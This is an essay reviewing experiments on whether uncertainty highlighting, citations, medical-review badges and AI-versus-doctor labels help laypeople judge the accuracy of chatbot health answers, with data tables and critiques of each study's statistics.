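In an experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues with 30 programmers, highlighting the least probable tokens was no better than no highlighting. Highlighting the tokens that programmers were most likely to change helped participants finish faster and make more targeted edits. But to predict those changes, the researchers first had nine other programmers correct the same pieces of code. A medical equivalent would have to predict which words a pharmacist would cross out, which would need a large supply of pharmacists' corrections. Colouring only the numbers, as Spatharioti and colleagues did, partly avoids the problem of synonyms, since a measurement such as a car's length has only one correct value. The method might also suit maximum doses for this reason.

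The opposite mistake, high confidence in a false statement, is more dangerous. LLMs trained only to predict text tend to have well-calibrated probabilities, so tokens with a probability of 80% are right about 80% of the time. According to *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), the later training that makes them useful as chatbots significantly weakens this match, partly because reward models often favour confident answers whether or not they are correct. This training, which also rewards headings and bold text, can therefore make the highlight colours less reliable.

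A method that worked with GPT-3, as in the car experiment, may not work with LLMs that reason before they answer, as many of today's strongest models do. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) replaced an LLM's reasoning with reasoning for the opposite conclusion. The LLM reversed its decision but still gave it a probability very close to 1. When it writes "safe" or "unsafe", it is only copying a conclusion it has already reached, so a green background on that word would show only that the answer agrees with the reasoning.

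Few readers currently see such colours. Spatharioti and colleagues had to use GPT-3 because OpenAI did not provide token probabilities for GPT-3.5. *LLM-FACETS* (2026) reports that no standard web interface known to its authors displays these probabilities visually for non-technical users.

### Colours on medical answers

Villavicencio and colleagues gave 192 people eight hard medical questions, each with an answer from GPT-4o mini. Half of the answers were wrong. The participants all had degrees but none worked in medicine, and they could follow links or search the web before deciding. One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw a score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning, or red shading on individual words. The researchers did not arrange for the shading to match the errors.

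| Uncertainty shown for | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.7% | 51.7% | 31.0 |
| The whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 21.5 |
| Each reasoning step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 30.1 |
| Each word | 88.6% | 57.3% | 31.3 |

Shading on words made people about six points more likely to accept an answer, whether it was right or wrong, and did not change their sensitivity to accuracy. The persuasive format in the 100-answer example showed the same pattern, although the shading was designed to make people careful. The differences in sensitivity between the groups were not statistically significant, including the apparent drop for the whole-answer score, and none of the displays improved the share of correct decisions. The diagram of reasoning steps also made people less likely to follow links or search the web. One participant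 who saw it hadn't checked because the AI tool seemed "to summarize all key information".

The quality of the signal is probably the main reason for the contrast with the car experiment. Villavicencio and colleagues used the LLM's scores without adjusting them, and suggest that overconfidence made the scores less useful. If a false statement has little or no red on it, the reader may take that as reassurance. The medical questions were also much harder to check than the length of a car. One participant reported verifying everything carefully through web searches and still got only half the questions right.

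Uncertainty highlighting also had little effect in a test of reasoning and estimation. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) had 400 people solve logic problems from a law school admission test and estimate the number of beans in a jar, first alone and then with advice from GPT-4o. Highlighting uncertain words changed reliance the least of the three interventions they tried, and it gave people a worse impression of the advice.

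Li and Aral found that uncertainty colours lowered trust in AI search answers even when some of the text was green for high confidence. Every coloured answer also had some orange for low confidence, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with the car experiment. Trust fell less when green appeared alongside the orange. Li and Aral placed the colours by hand, according to whether web pages supported each statement, so their result is only weak evidence about highlighting based on token probabilities. Lower trust is also compatible with better judgement. In the car experiment, participants rated the results as slightly less reliable with colours, but the share of correct choices doubled.

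Colour-coding an answer can also raise trust. In *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024), people trusted an LLM more when every phrase in its answer was coloured to show a factuality score, although the researchers had made up the scores.

Readers may also misunderstand what the colours mean. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight people about labels and percentages that showed a chatbot's confidence. Some took 85% to be the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was right, or the share that came from the source. One person thought high confidence meant the chatbot had already double-checked, "so I wouldn't need to do that". The researchers also ran an experiment with 5,151 people, in which such indicators had only a small effect on how accurate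 and trustworthy an answer seemed. People were sceptical of medical answers whichever indicator they saw.

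## Do citations raise trust even when they do not support the answer?

Colours can show readers which dose to doubt, and a citation gives them somewhere to check it. A citation also signals authority, because it suggests that a hospital or regulator supports the answer, even if the reader never opens the link.

Citations raised trust ratings slightly in two experiments, and in the larger one a bad link did not detectably lower them. In a third experiment, which recorded decisions, accurate sources helped people reject wrong answers. Patients' trust in a cited answer should therefore depend on how often the chatbot's sources support its claims.

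### Identical answers with and without links

Li and Aral ran a preregistered experiment with 4,927 US adults in March and April 2024. Everyone read the same nine answers from Google's AI search. Five were about policy disputes, such as whether gun control reduces crime. The others covered inflation, jobs replaced by AI, climate change, and how often adults need vaccines.

Li and Aral randomly assigned participants to six groups, which saw identical text with different features around it. Participants rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy each answer was on a seven-point scale. The trust score was the average of these five ratings, with bias reversed. Participants also rated how willing they were to share the answer with a friend.

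| Change | Trust | Willingness to share |
|---|---|---|
| References added | +0.091 | +0.121 |
| One bad link, instead of only valid links | −0.021 (not significant) | −0.008 (not significant) |
| Uncertainty colours added | −0.157 | −0.179 |
| Orange (doubtful) only, instead of orange and green | −0.338 | −0.490 |
| Few users found it helpful, instead of most | −0.213 | −0.286 |
| Explanation of how AI search works added | −0.011 (not significant) | +0.011 (not significant) |
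| Same text shown as an ordinary, non-AI result | +0.043 | +0.141 |

References raised trust slightly, by less than a tenth of the usual spread in people's ratings. The effect is also less certain than it appears in the main analysis, which treats each person's nine ratings as if they came from nine people. Li and Aral avoided this problem in a second test by randomly reshuffling the group assignments 500 times. The effect of references on trust remained significant (p = 0.030), but that p-value corresponds to a range of roughly 0.01 to 0.17 points. The small trust advantage of ordinary search results was no longer significant in this test.

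The colours lowered trust more than references raised it. If people saw the two colour schemes about equally often, nearly all of the fall would have come from orange alone.

### What happened when a link was bad

People in the references group saw some answers with only valid links and some with an invalid one. They trusted both kinds almost equally, and Li and Aral conclude that references raise trust whether or not they are valid. Trust was no lower for an answer with an invalid link even when it was the first answer shown, which people spent the most time reading.

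The test was mild, though. Li and Aral replaced only one link in an answer, and each person saw just three answers with a bad link. In five of the seven answers they altered, the replacement was a broken link, which looks normal until someone clicks on it. People shown references made about 0.33 more clicks per page than people without them. Even if all those extra clicks were on links, that is only about one link for every three answers, so most people probably never opened a bad one.

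In the other two answers, the replacement link worked but led to an irrelevant page. This is closer to what a patient might find when following a chatbot's citation, but the estimate for these links has a margin of error of about ±0.13 points, which is larger than the whole benefit of references. The experiment therefore shows very little about irrelevant links.

Li and Aral left the answers on vaccines and inflation out of this comparison because Google's original versions were already faulty. The vaccine answer recommended a tetanus and diphtheria booster every ten years for people aged 19 to 26, but the page it cited gives a much wider age range for it. An older adult who believed the answer might skip a booster. The inflation answer included advice on fighting *deflation*, such as raising government spending, and cited an article about deflation.

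References significantly raised trust in the faulty inflation answer, but not in the vaccine answer or in one about universal healthcare. Citations may still raise trust in health answers. With about 800 people in each group, an effect of 0.09 points would usually not be statistically significant on a single topic.

### One citation or five

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask ChatGPT ten questions of their own. The researchers cut each answer to three sentences and showed it with zero, one or five citations. Each citation was a small number that revealed a web address when someone hovered over it. People rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

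Ding and colleagues gave some participants relevant citations and others random ones. They found the relevant citations by searching Google for the text of the answer and taking the top results, so these were pages on the same subject that ChatGPT may never have used. The random citations came from other people's questions.

Trust averaged 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. Relative to the spread of the ratings, the increase is about twice what Li and Aral found. The difference between one citation and five was not significant, and Ding and colleagues suggest that one is enough to reassure people. If so, people are probably reacting to the presence of a source, since those who weighed the evidence should have trusted answers with five citations more.

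The evidence that random citations raise trust is thin, although the paper's abstract states that they do. Answers with random citations were trusted 0.27 points less than answers with relevant ones. In the regression, they were trusted about 0.13 points more than answers with no citations, but the paper doesn't report whether that difference is significant. The one direct comparison it reports covers only answers whose random citations people checked. Those answers averaged 7.55, slightly below answers with no citations, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.38).

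### Why bad citations mattered in only one study

Participants who got random citations in Ding's experiment saw them for all ten questions, while Li and Aral's participants saw only one bad link in each of three answers. Someone who has just typed a question can also easily recognize an unrelated web address, but can't tell that a link is broken without opening it.

This would explain the difference if people had looked at the citations, but they seldom did. Ding's participants hovered over a citation in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had one, or 9.8%. In the other answers, they could not see whether a citation was random or relevant. If people checked one in ten of the answers with random citations, their trust in the checked answers would have had to fall by nearly 3 points to lower the average by 0.27. Trust in the checked answers was only about 0.6 points below the average for all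 answers with citations.

Most of the gap must then have another cause, and chance is a plausible one. The published code treats about 3,000 ratings as independent, although each person gave ten. If one person's ratings had a correlation of 0.3 with each other, the correct margin of error would be almost twice as wide. The general benefit of citations would then barely remain statistically significant, and the penalty for random ones would no longer be significant. The two studies may therefore not disagree, and neither provides good evidence that readers notice a bad citation.

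### Did checking lower trust?

Ding and colleagues also found that people who checked a citation trusted the answer less. They had predicted this from the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that trusting someone means not monitoring them. On that account, people check because they already doubt the answer. They describe the result in the abstract as "a significant decrease in trust when participants checked the citations", which readers could easily take to mean that checking caused the doubt.

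The data can't show whether checking a citation lowered trust or low trust led people to check, because people gave only one rating per answer. Someone who found an answer implausible might hover over the citation to see where it came from and then give the low rating they would have given anyway. Difficult topics could also make people both check more and trust less. People who checked a random citation didn't trust the next few answers any less, which is a little surprising if checking had damaged their trust in the chatbot.

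To find out how checking a source affects trust, an experimenter would have to ask a random half of the readers to open it, or record trust before and after readers open it. Some researchers have tried to get readers to open sources, but mainly to make the readers more careful.

The number of citations may affect checking even though it doesn't affect trust. In Ding's experiment, 59 of the 101 people who saw five citations checked at least one during the session, compared with 24 of the 96 who saw a single citation. But the first group also had five times as many citations to hover over, and some people may have hovered over one by accident.

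### Sources that exposed wrong answers

Neither experiment varied whether the answers were right, so neither can show whether citations help people match their trust to an answer's accuracy. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) did vary accuracy in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They gave 308 people difficult factual questions, such as whether the lungs or the skin contain a higher percentage of water. An AI system answered half of the questions correctly and half incorrectly. Some answers came with a paragraph of explanation, some with links to three sources, some with both and some with neither.

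| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 |

The first row looks odd because Kim and colleagues deliberately picked questions that most people get wrong, so the incorrect answers seemed more plausible. Without an explanation, adding sources improved sensitivity to accuracy by about 16 percentage points, and the interaction between sources and correctness was significant (p = 0.002). With an explanation, the improvement was about 8 points.

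Sources raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones, though the increase for right answers was not significant on its own. On these figures, sources would help regardless of how often the system was right and whether accepting a wrong answer did more harm than rejecting a right one. The explanations made people more likely to accept any answer, right or wrong, so their value depends on both of these factors.

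When Kim and colleagues added sources to an incorrect answer with no explanation, people's rating of how well the answer was justified rose from 2.81 to 3.90 out of 7, but fewer people accepted it. Ratings alone would therefore have made the effect of the sources look more worrying. The studies by Li and Aral and by Ding and colleagues relied on ratings, so their participants might also have been more discerning if asked to make a decision.

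Some of the benefit probably came from reading the sources. People opened at least one in about a quarter of the cases where they could. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source still gave the wrong answer most of the time, but they were right more often than those who didn't (37.0% compared with 24.2%). They may have been more careful to begin with.

Most people (189 of 308) never opened a source. Some judged answers by whether they had links, and 29 wrote that they had gone against Theta's answer because it had no sources. Judging answers this way is reasonable if a system can find sources only for true claims, but not if it can attach a respectable link to any claim.

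The sources in this experiment were all real and relevant, and mostly accurate. They came from Perplexity, an AI search engine, and often contradicted Theta when it was wrong. Kim and colleagues warn that broken or worthless sources would probably not help and might make a wrong answer look more trustworthy. Their result is compatible with Li and Aral's, because accurate sources can help people find errors, but people who don't open the links can't tell accurate sources from bad ones.

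### Contradictions and mismatched sources

The text of an answer can also reveal an error. Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction. One listed skin as containing more water than lungs, but gave figures of 64% for skin and 83% for lungs. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones.

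The contradictions arose by chance in three questions, so other features of those questions may explain part of the difference. Still, about 70% acceptance is high for an answer that contradicts itself within a single paragraph. A contradiction between two cells of a medical table could be harder to spot, because a reader would need to know that the two facts conflict.

Sohn, Hong and Park, in *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, tested whether an expression of doubt in a chatbot's answer prompts people to check its source. Participants answered trivia questions with a chatbot whose citations either supported the answer or led to an unrelated page. They opened the source 70% of the time when the answer began with "I'm not sure", compared with 30% when it did not. After opening an unrelated source, they accepted 16% of the answers.

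The pilot had six participants, which is too few to support a general conclusion. Sohn and colleagues report that stated doubt reduced acceptance more when the citation was unrelated, but the reduction was six answers out of 60, compared with four out of 60 when the citation matched. The published figures also don't fit together well. They imply that people who didn't open the source accepted 99% of the answers with an unrelated citation and 62% of those with a matching one, although they had little way of knowing which was which. Stated doubt is still worth testing in a proper trial, since a chatbot could be set to express it only when there is a reason for it.

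### Do medical citations support the answers?

*When fluency outpaces provenance*, a paper on health misinformation from AI, distinguishes between whether a source exists, whether it supports the particular claim, and whether it suits the reader's situation. A real leaflet on children's ibuprofen could support a claim about dosage but be the wrong source for an adult with kidney disease. A list of links often shows only that the sources exist, and sometimes it does not show that they do.

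Invented links used to be a serious problem. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) describes a test of five leading LLMs in which four made up a significant proportion of their web addresses. The fifth, which searched the web before answering, did not have this problem. More recently, in *Authority Signals in AI Cited Health Sources*, Jacques, Datuowei and colleagues (2026) collected 618 links that ChatGPT 5.2 Pro gave in reply to 100 health questions, and discarded only three because the pages wouldn't load.

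Chatbots still invent references. Researchers who asked chatbots about rosacea found some from ChatGPT-5.2 as well. Fake references are particularly harmful to careful patients because, as *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* points out, they can mislead people who try to verify what they have read. But almost all links now work, so a working link is a poor reason for confidence.

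The Stanford test used a system called SourceCheckup, which generates medical questions like those people post on health forums and collects a chatbot's answers and sources. It splits each answer into separate statements and checks whether the sources support each one. For example, it would split "Too much acetaminophen can damage the liver, so people with liver disease should ask a doctor" into one statement about the danger and another about who should ask a doctor. The early version covered 1,200 questions and more than 40,000 pairs of statements and sources.

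Kevin Wu and colleagues published a later version in *Nature Communications* in 2025. Its best-known finding, which Jacques and colleagues also cite, is that between 50% and 90% of LLMs' health answers were not fully supported by their sources. These figures can be high even when most statements are supported, because a single unsupported statement makes the whole answer count as not fully supported. For example, if an answer has ten statements and each independently has a 95% chance of being supported, the chance that all ten are supported is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

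The figures for single statements are more informative. For GPT-4o with web search, the sources failed to support about 30% of statements, and nearly half of the answers were not fully supported, so the unsupported statements must have been concentrated in certain answers. If all the answers were about the same length, roughly 60% of the statements in the answers that were not fully supported lacked support. A patient who finds that a citation does not support one claim therefore has good reason to distrust the rest of the answer.

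A statement can be true even if the cited source doesn't support it. A chatbot may correctly state, based on its training, that ibuprofen can harm the kidneys, but cite a page that mentions only the stomach. The citation then gives the reader no extra reason to believe the claim. GPT-4o is also several generations old, and newer models probably match claims to sources better, though Jacques and colleagues did not test this.

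Restricting a chatbot to a fixed set of documents seems to help. *The Effectiveness of a Custom AI Chatbot for Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* describes a chatbot with its own reference documents. It cited them in 32 of 44 answers, and the evaluators found no cited topic missing from the documents. They judged 30 of those 32 answers completely appropriate. The 12 answers without these citations came from the LLM's general knowledge and included a disclaimer. The questions were hand-picked and all about one disease, so the task would be much harder for a general chatbot.

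In interviews for *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, doctors in the United States and the Netherlands also said that checking an LLM's references gave them a sense of security. One used Perplexity because it shows its sources. These doctors could judge whether a source was reliable and whether the answer made sense. A patient may lack both the medical knowledge and access to the journal, and checking is extra work when the chatbot has already given a convenient answer.

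### Hospital names and "medically reviewed" labels

Readers can see whose page is cited without opening the link. In January 2026, Jacques and colleagues recorded which organizations ChatGPT cited and what signs of authority their pages had. They classed 75.7% of the 615 working sources as established institutions. Hospitals and other medical institutions made up 30.6% of the total and government bodies 19.3%, but only 5.7% were peer-reviewed journals. The established institutions also included Wikipedia, the most cited source at 10.7%, and leaving it out of that category lowers the share to 65%.

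These are mostly respectable sources, and a patient who opened them would often find good information. Their names may also make a wrong answer more convincing. ChatGPT's second most cited source was the Mayo Clinic, a large US hospital system, and an answer that misstates a Mayo Clinic page still has the clinic's name beside it. Jacques and colleagues examined the cited pages but not the claims ChatGPT drew from them, so a high share of hospitals in the list doesn't show that the answers were accurate.

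The usual advice for judging a health page is to look for a medically qualified author, a statement that an expert has reviewed the text, references and a recent date. Many of the cited pages lacked these features. No author was named on 64.7% of them, and only 7.0% gave both a name and credentials. Only 29.6% stated that they had been medically reviewed, and 39.2% listed references. About 41% were dated before 2020 or had no date.

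Statements of medical review were also most common where a reader might least expect them:

| Type of source | Pages that stated a medical review |
|---|---|
| Commercial health sites | 71.1% |
| Medical institutions | 49.5% |
| Government bodies | 13.4% |
| Peer-reviewed journals | 11.4% |
| Small practices and clinics | 4.1% |
| Encyclopedias | 1.5% |

Someone who preferred pages with such a statement would tend to choose commercial sites such as Healthline over the UK's National Health Service. Commercial sites lack a public institution's reputation, so they have more reason to advertise their checks. Those checks may be thorough, but readers can infer little about a government page from a missing statement, and journals have peer review even when the page doesn't mention it.

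A "reviewed by a doctor" badge or a hospital logo on every answer a chatbot gave would be no better a guide to accuracy than bold text. It could help if it appeared only on answers that a doctor had actually read, but doctors can't read millions of new answers a day. (Naming a doctor as the author is a separate matter, which researchers have tested directly.)

A company could more easily have doctors review the pages its chatbot uses than the answers it gives, and then display a badge for that review. The badge would be truthful, but a patient could easily think that doctors had reviewed the answer too. Even if a doctor had approved every word of a page on acetaminophen, the chatbot could still list that page's warning under ibuprofen.

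## Does it matter whether an answer is labelled as a doctor's or an AI's?

In most experiments with laypeople, labelling a health answer as an AI's rather than a doctor's lowers trust a little. Yet when readers see no label, they often trust AI-written text as much as a doctor's, or more. These findings are compatible because readers can find the text itself trustworthy and still trust it less when told an AI wrote it. It is much less clear whether a label helps readers distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

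### AI answers without a label

In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (2025; first posted in 2024 as *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*), Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues tested how laypeople judge medical answers when they don't know who wrote them. They took 150 patients' questions and doctors' replies from HealthTap, an online health service, and had OpenAI's GPT-3 answer the same questions. Four doctors then judged whether each AI answer was accurate, choosing "yes", "maybe" or "no". By these ratings, 56% of the AI answers had high accuracy and 44% had low accuracy.

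For the experiments, the team chose 30 doctors' answers, 30 high-accuracy AI answers and 30 low-accuracy ones. Each participant read ten.

In the first experiment, 98 people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right about 50% of the time for doctors' answers, 53% for high-accuracy AI answers and 50% for low-accuracy ones, which is close to chance. They were fairly confident in their guesses, at nearly 4 on a scale of 1 to 5, and about as confident when wrong as when right.

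In the second experiment, another 96 people rated the answers as if they were the patient, again without knowing the source.

| Average rating | Doctors | AI, high accuracy | AI, low accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understood the answer (1 to 5) | 3.97 | 4.58 | 4.48 |
| Considered it valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Found it trustworthy (1 to 5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Found it complete and satisfactory (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
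| Would follow the advice (1 to 5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

High-accuracy AI answers scored significantly higher than doctors' answers on every measure in the table except willingness to follow the advice. Readers also understood the low-accuracy AI answers better than the doctors', and otherwise rated the two about equally. Readers trusted high-accuracy AI answers only 0.20 points more than low-accuracy ones, and Shekar and colleagues don't report that difference as significant.

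"Overtrust" is a slightly strong word for this, because low-accuracy answers weren't always wrong. An answer that got one "yes" and three "maybes" counted as low-accuracy. The doctors who gave these ratings also knew that an AI had written the answers, which may have made them harsher. Three of them later rated the HealthTap doctors' answers too, and scored the AI answers significantly lower. Six other doctors rated both sets without knowing the source and found no significant difference in accuracy, which supports the readers who liked the AI answers as much as the doctors'.

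The doctors' answers were also not at their best. As PsyPost's *Startling study finds people overtrust AI generated medical advice* points out, doctors tend to contribute to such forums voluntarily and probably weren't trying to write the most thorough answers they could. One reply, about taping an athlete's fingers, contained "iif" and "doesnt", and another began by repeating most of the patient's question. The doctors' and AI's answers did not differ significantly in length or on a standard readability formula, but such formulas don't count typing errors or muddled sentences. Some of the preference for the AI's answers may have come from their tidier writing.

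The 44% figure comes from GPT-3, which is many generations old, so it doesn't show how often today's chatbots are wrong. The lasting result is that readers couldn't tell a doctor's answer from an AI's and barely distinguished the AI answers that doctors accepted from those that doctors doubted. Better models make fewer errors, but they don't give readers more medical knowledge to spot the rest. Readers are sometimes more discerning, though. In *But it sounded confident* (2026), inaccurate chatbot advice significantly lowered trust.

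Other studies have also found favourable ratings for AI text. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a 2026 systematic review, concluded that evaluators often judged LLM answers more complete, informative or helpful than doctors' answers. The LLM answers also tended to be longer. Doctors did as well or better on some specialized questions, such as those about autism.

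### A nurse, an "AI nurse" and ChatGPT

In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026) report a preregistered experiment with 1,502 US adults in July 2025. They told participants that the advice came from a registered nurse replying through a patient portal, from an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or from ChatGPT.

Participants read about one person who wanted to lower their cholesterol and another who had chest discomfort. Some saw the advice most people would expect, which was to cut down on saturated fat and to go to the emergency room. Others saw advice that was also accurate but more surprising. It recommended full-fat dairy with fewer carbohydrates for the first person, and acid reflux treatment for the second, whose circumstances made a heart attack unlikely.

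| | Credibility of the advice (1 to 5) | Should the person follow it? (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Human nurse | 3.53 | 3.36 |
| AI nurse | 3.13 | 3.20 |
| ChatGPT | 3.21 | 3.22 |
| Expected advice | 3.46 | 3.40 |
| Surprising advice | 3.12 | 3.12 |

People trusted a nurse more when they thought the nurse was human, and the difference was clear but modest. Calling the AI a nurse did not raise trust compared with calling it ChatGPT.

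Landrum and colleagues conclude that the message mattered more than the source. That is true for ratings of whether the advice was worth following, which fell by 0.28 points when the advice was surprising and by about 0.15 points when it was labelled as an AI's. For credibility, the two effects were about the same size.

Surprising advice lost more credibility when it was about chest pain (0.48 points) than when it was about diet (0.20), and this penalty did not differ significantly between the three sources. Doubting a reassuring answer about chest pain is understandable, since a needless trip to hospital is better than an untreated heart attack. All the advice was accurate, though, so people were rating correct answers as less credible because they were unexpected. People might also find a wrong answer more credible if it matched their expectations, but Landrum and colleagues didn't test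 any clearly wrong advice.

The experiment probably overstates how much labels matter in everyday use. The researchers excluded anyone who failed a question about where the advice came from, so every remaining participant had noticed the label. People skimming a web page may not notice it.

### People who are sceptical of doctors

Landrum and colleagues also measured medical scepticism, using statements such as "I understand my health better than most doctors do". In what they consider their most important result, more sceptical people rated the AI nurse as more competent and tended to rate the human nurse as less competent.

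The reversal is only partial. Scepticism correlated weakly with the AI nurse's rated competence (0.18), and its correlations with the rated competence of the human nurse (−0.08) and ChatGPT (−0.04) were not statistically significant. Sceptics did see the human nurse as somewhat less honest and well-meaning (−0.13). If the published coefficients are in standard deviations, as they seem to be, the human nurse's lead in competence would disappear only for the very few people who are about 2.5 standard deviations more sceptical than average. Most sceptics would still rate the human nurse as more competent, but by a smaller margin than other people do. The analysis was also exploratory, so it needs replication.

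These results fit poorly with the machine heuristic, because an AI label should have raised trust if people judged health advice mainly by a belief that machines are objective. Landrum and colleagues also expected people to see less political bias in advice from an AI. They tested this with a third scenario, about freezing eggs to preserve fertility, in which the advice was neutral or leaned liberal or conservative. People saw no less bias when the advice came from an AI, but most saw no bias in any version, so there was little perceived bias for an AI label to reduce.

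### Separating the label from the text

Sun, Ma and colleagues (2025) varied both the label and the text, which helps to explain why the two lines of research seem to conflict. They took 75 health questions that professionals had answered and had GPT-4 write answers of similar length. They labelled each answer as coming from "Human Professionals" or "Artificial Intelligence", regardless of who had written it. In an online survey, 142 people each read six answers, and in a laboratory study, 40 people each read 12. More than 90% of participants in each study were under 35.

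| Who wrote the answer | Label | Trust in the survey (1 to 5) | Trust in the laboratory (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional | Human | 4.01 | 3.67 |
| Professional | AI | 3.76 | 3.56 |
| GPT-4 | Human | 4.07 | 3.92 |
| GPT-4 | AI | 3.87 | 3.78 |

In both studies, people trusted GPT-4's text more than the professionals' but trusted any text less when it had an AI label. In the laboratory, Sun and colleagues found that the label lowered trust by about the same amount for both kinds of text, with no sign of a difference (p = 0.71).

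Shekar and colleagues' second experiment compared different texts without labels, so it measured the advantage of AI writing. Landrum and colleagues compared labels on advice that ChatGPT had written, including the advice attributed to a nurse, so they measured the disadvantage of being known as an AI. Li and Aral also studied the effect of labels and found that people trusted search answers slightly less when told that AI had made them, though that difference was not robust.

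General opinion surveys also come closer to measuring reactions to the label, because respondents aren't judging a particular text. In *Patient and Family Perspectives on Generative AI Tools in Rare Diseases* (2026), 39.1% of 115 respondents called AI health information less trustworthy than traditional sources, and only 6.1% called it more trustworthy. Some of these respondents might well prefer an AI answer to a doctor's if they saw the two without labels.

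When every label is truthful, the outcome depends on which effect is larger. In Sun's survey, professionals' answers with a human label scored higher than GPT-4's with an AI label, 4.01 to 3.87. In the laboratory, GPT-4's answers scored higher, 3.78 to 3.67. Participants there read answers from both sources, which may have made the differences in writing easier to notice.

Presentation may explain most of those differences. Participants said the AI answers were simpler, better structured and more objective in tone. Three of the 13 statements in the trust questionnaire were about clear structure and ease of reading, so GPT-4's answers could have scored higher on trust because they were easier to read, even if people were no more likely to believe them.

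### Can eye movements reveal trust?

In the laboratory, Sun and colleagues also recorded participants' eye movements, heart activity, skin temperature and skin conductance. They trained statistical models to predict from these signals whether a person's trust score for an answer was above or below the median. The best model used only eye movements and was right 73% of the time for people whose data it had not been trained on.

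Guessing at random would be right about half the time, so eye movements contain some information about how much trust people will report. But the model was right only 73% of the time, and that was the best result from 20 combinations of models and signals, so it probably overstates the accuracy somewhat. The eye tracker also recorded people while they filled in the trust questionnaire, and those who gave lower ratings moved their eyes around it more. If the model used this information, it may partly have detected hesitation over the ratings instead of doubt while reading.

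Most importantly, the model predicted people's reported trust, not whether that trust was justified. Sun and colleagues had removed any AI answers with harmful content and did not compare correct answers with incorrect ones. The model could therefore predict high trust whether the answer a person believed was correct or incorrect.

None of the other bodily signals correlated significantly with trust, and their meaning is uncertain. Sun and colleagues interpret warmer skin as a sign of more stress when reporting their results but of less stress when discussing them.

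### Do labels help readers reject wrong answers?

Like bold text, an AI label appears on both right and wrong answers, so it could help only by making people read more carefully. One of Sun's participants wrote that an AI label "makes me trust it less and view the information more critically". If many readers did this and caught errors, the label would lower trust in wrong answers more than in right ones.

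Shekar and colleagues' third experiment comes closest to testing this, because it varied both the label and the accuracy of the AI answers. They told each of 100 people that all the answers came from a "Doctor", from "AI" or from a "Doctor assisted by AI", then showed everyone a mixture of doctors' and AI answers. The labels had little effect on most ratings, but people trusted high-accuracy AI answers more with the "Doctor" label than with either of the others (p = 0.013 compared with "AI"). The label made no detectable difference to trust in low-accuracy AI answers (p = 0.49).

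Taken at face value, this means that an "AI" label would lower trust in good answers and leave trust in bad ones unchanged, compared with a "Doctor" label. Readers' trust would therefore depend less on whether an answer is accurate.

The evidence is too thin to support that conclusion. Only about 33 people saw each label. A significant effect on one kind of answer and a non-significant effect on another don't show that the two effects differ, and Shekar and colleagues don't report a direct test of the difference. They also collected eight ratings of each answer, which made it more likely that at least one result would be significant by chance.

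The poor result for "Doctor assisted by AI" should be tested in a larger trial, because the label describes a real situation. Shekar and colleagues note that hospital systems including Stanford Health Care have begun using LLMs to respond to patients' messages. If a doctor checks each reply, truthfully labelling it "Doctor assisted by AI" may reduce trust as much as labelling it "AI", even though the check should make the reply more reliable. The exact wording may matter, since Sun and colleagues cite research by Epstein and colleagues in which people viewed "AI-assisted" content more favourably than "AI-generated" content.

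Medical training doesn't seem to stop people from relying on wrong advice. In *Do as AI say* (2021), physicians often failed to dismiss inaccurate diagnostic advice, whether it supposedly came from an AI or another person. Doctors also aren't always biased against AI. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, physicians rated advice more highly when it was labelled as coming from an AI than from a human radiologist. All of that advice was correct, so the experiment can't show whether the AI label would also have made them more willing to accept errors.

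Labelling some answers may also affect how readers judge the unlabelled ones. Sun and colleagues warn of an "implied truth effect", in which readers assume that unlabelled content is accurate. A reader who has learned to be wary of AI labels could then be less careful with a wrong answer that has no label.

### A verdict without reasons

Lower trust in AI may not stop AI answers from changing people's minds. In *Right, No Matter Why*, Sergeeva and colleagues (2023) asked 300 people in the United States to rate how sure they were that each of ten health statements was true or false. An AI assistant then gave its verdict, which was wrong for half the statements, and people rated each statement again. One group saw only the verdict ("likely to be TRUE" or "FALSE"), while the others also saw an explanation that was either plausible or obviously poor.

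A verdict with no explanation moved between 43% and 67% of people towards it, depending on the statement. Adding a poor explanation made little difference, while a plausible one usually increased the effect.

Sergeeva and colleagues don't report sensitivity to accuracy, but their published percentages allow a rough estimate. Assuming the paper numbers its statements consistently, bare verdicts moved an average of 55% of people when they were wrong and 60% when they were right. With plausible explanations, wrong verdicts moved 72% and right ones 66%. These figures suggest that people weren't good at resisting wrong verdicts. They don't prove that explanations made people worse at judging, because the statements differed and people who already agreed with a correct verdict had less room to move.

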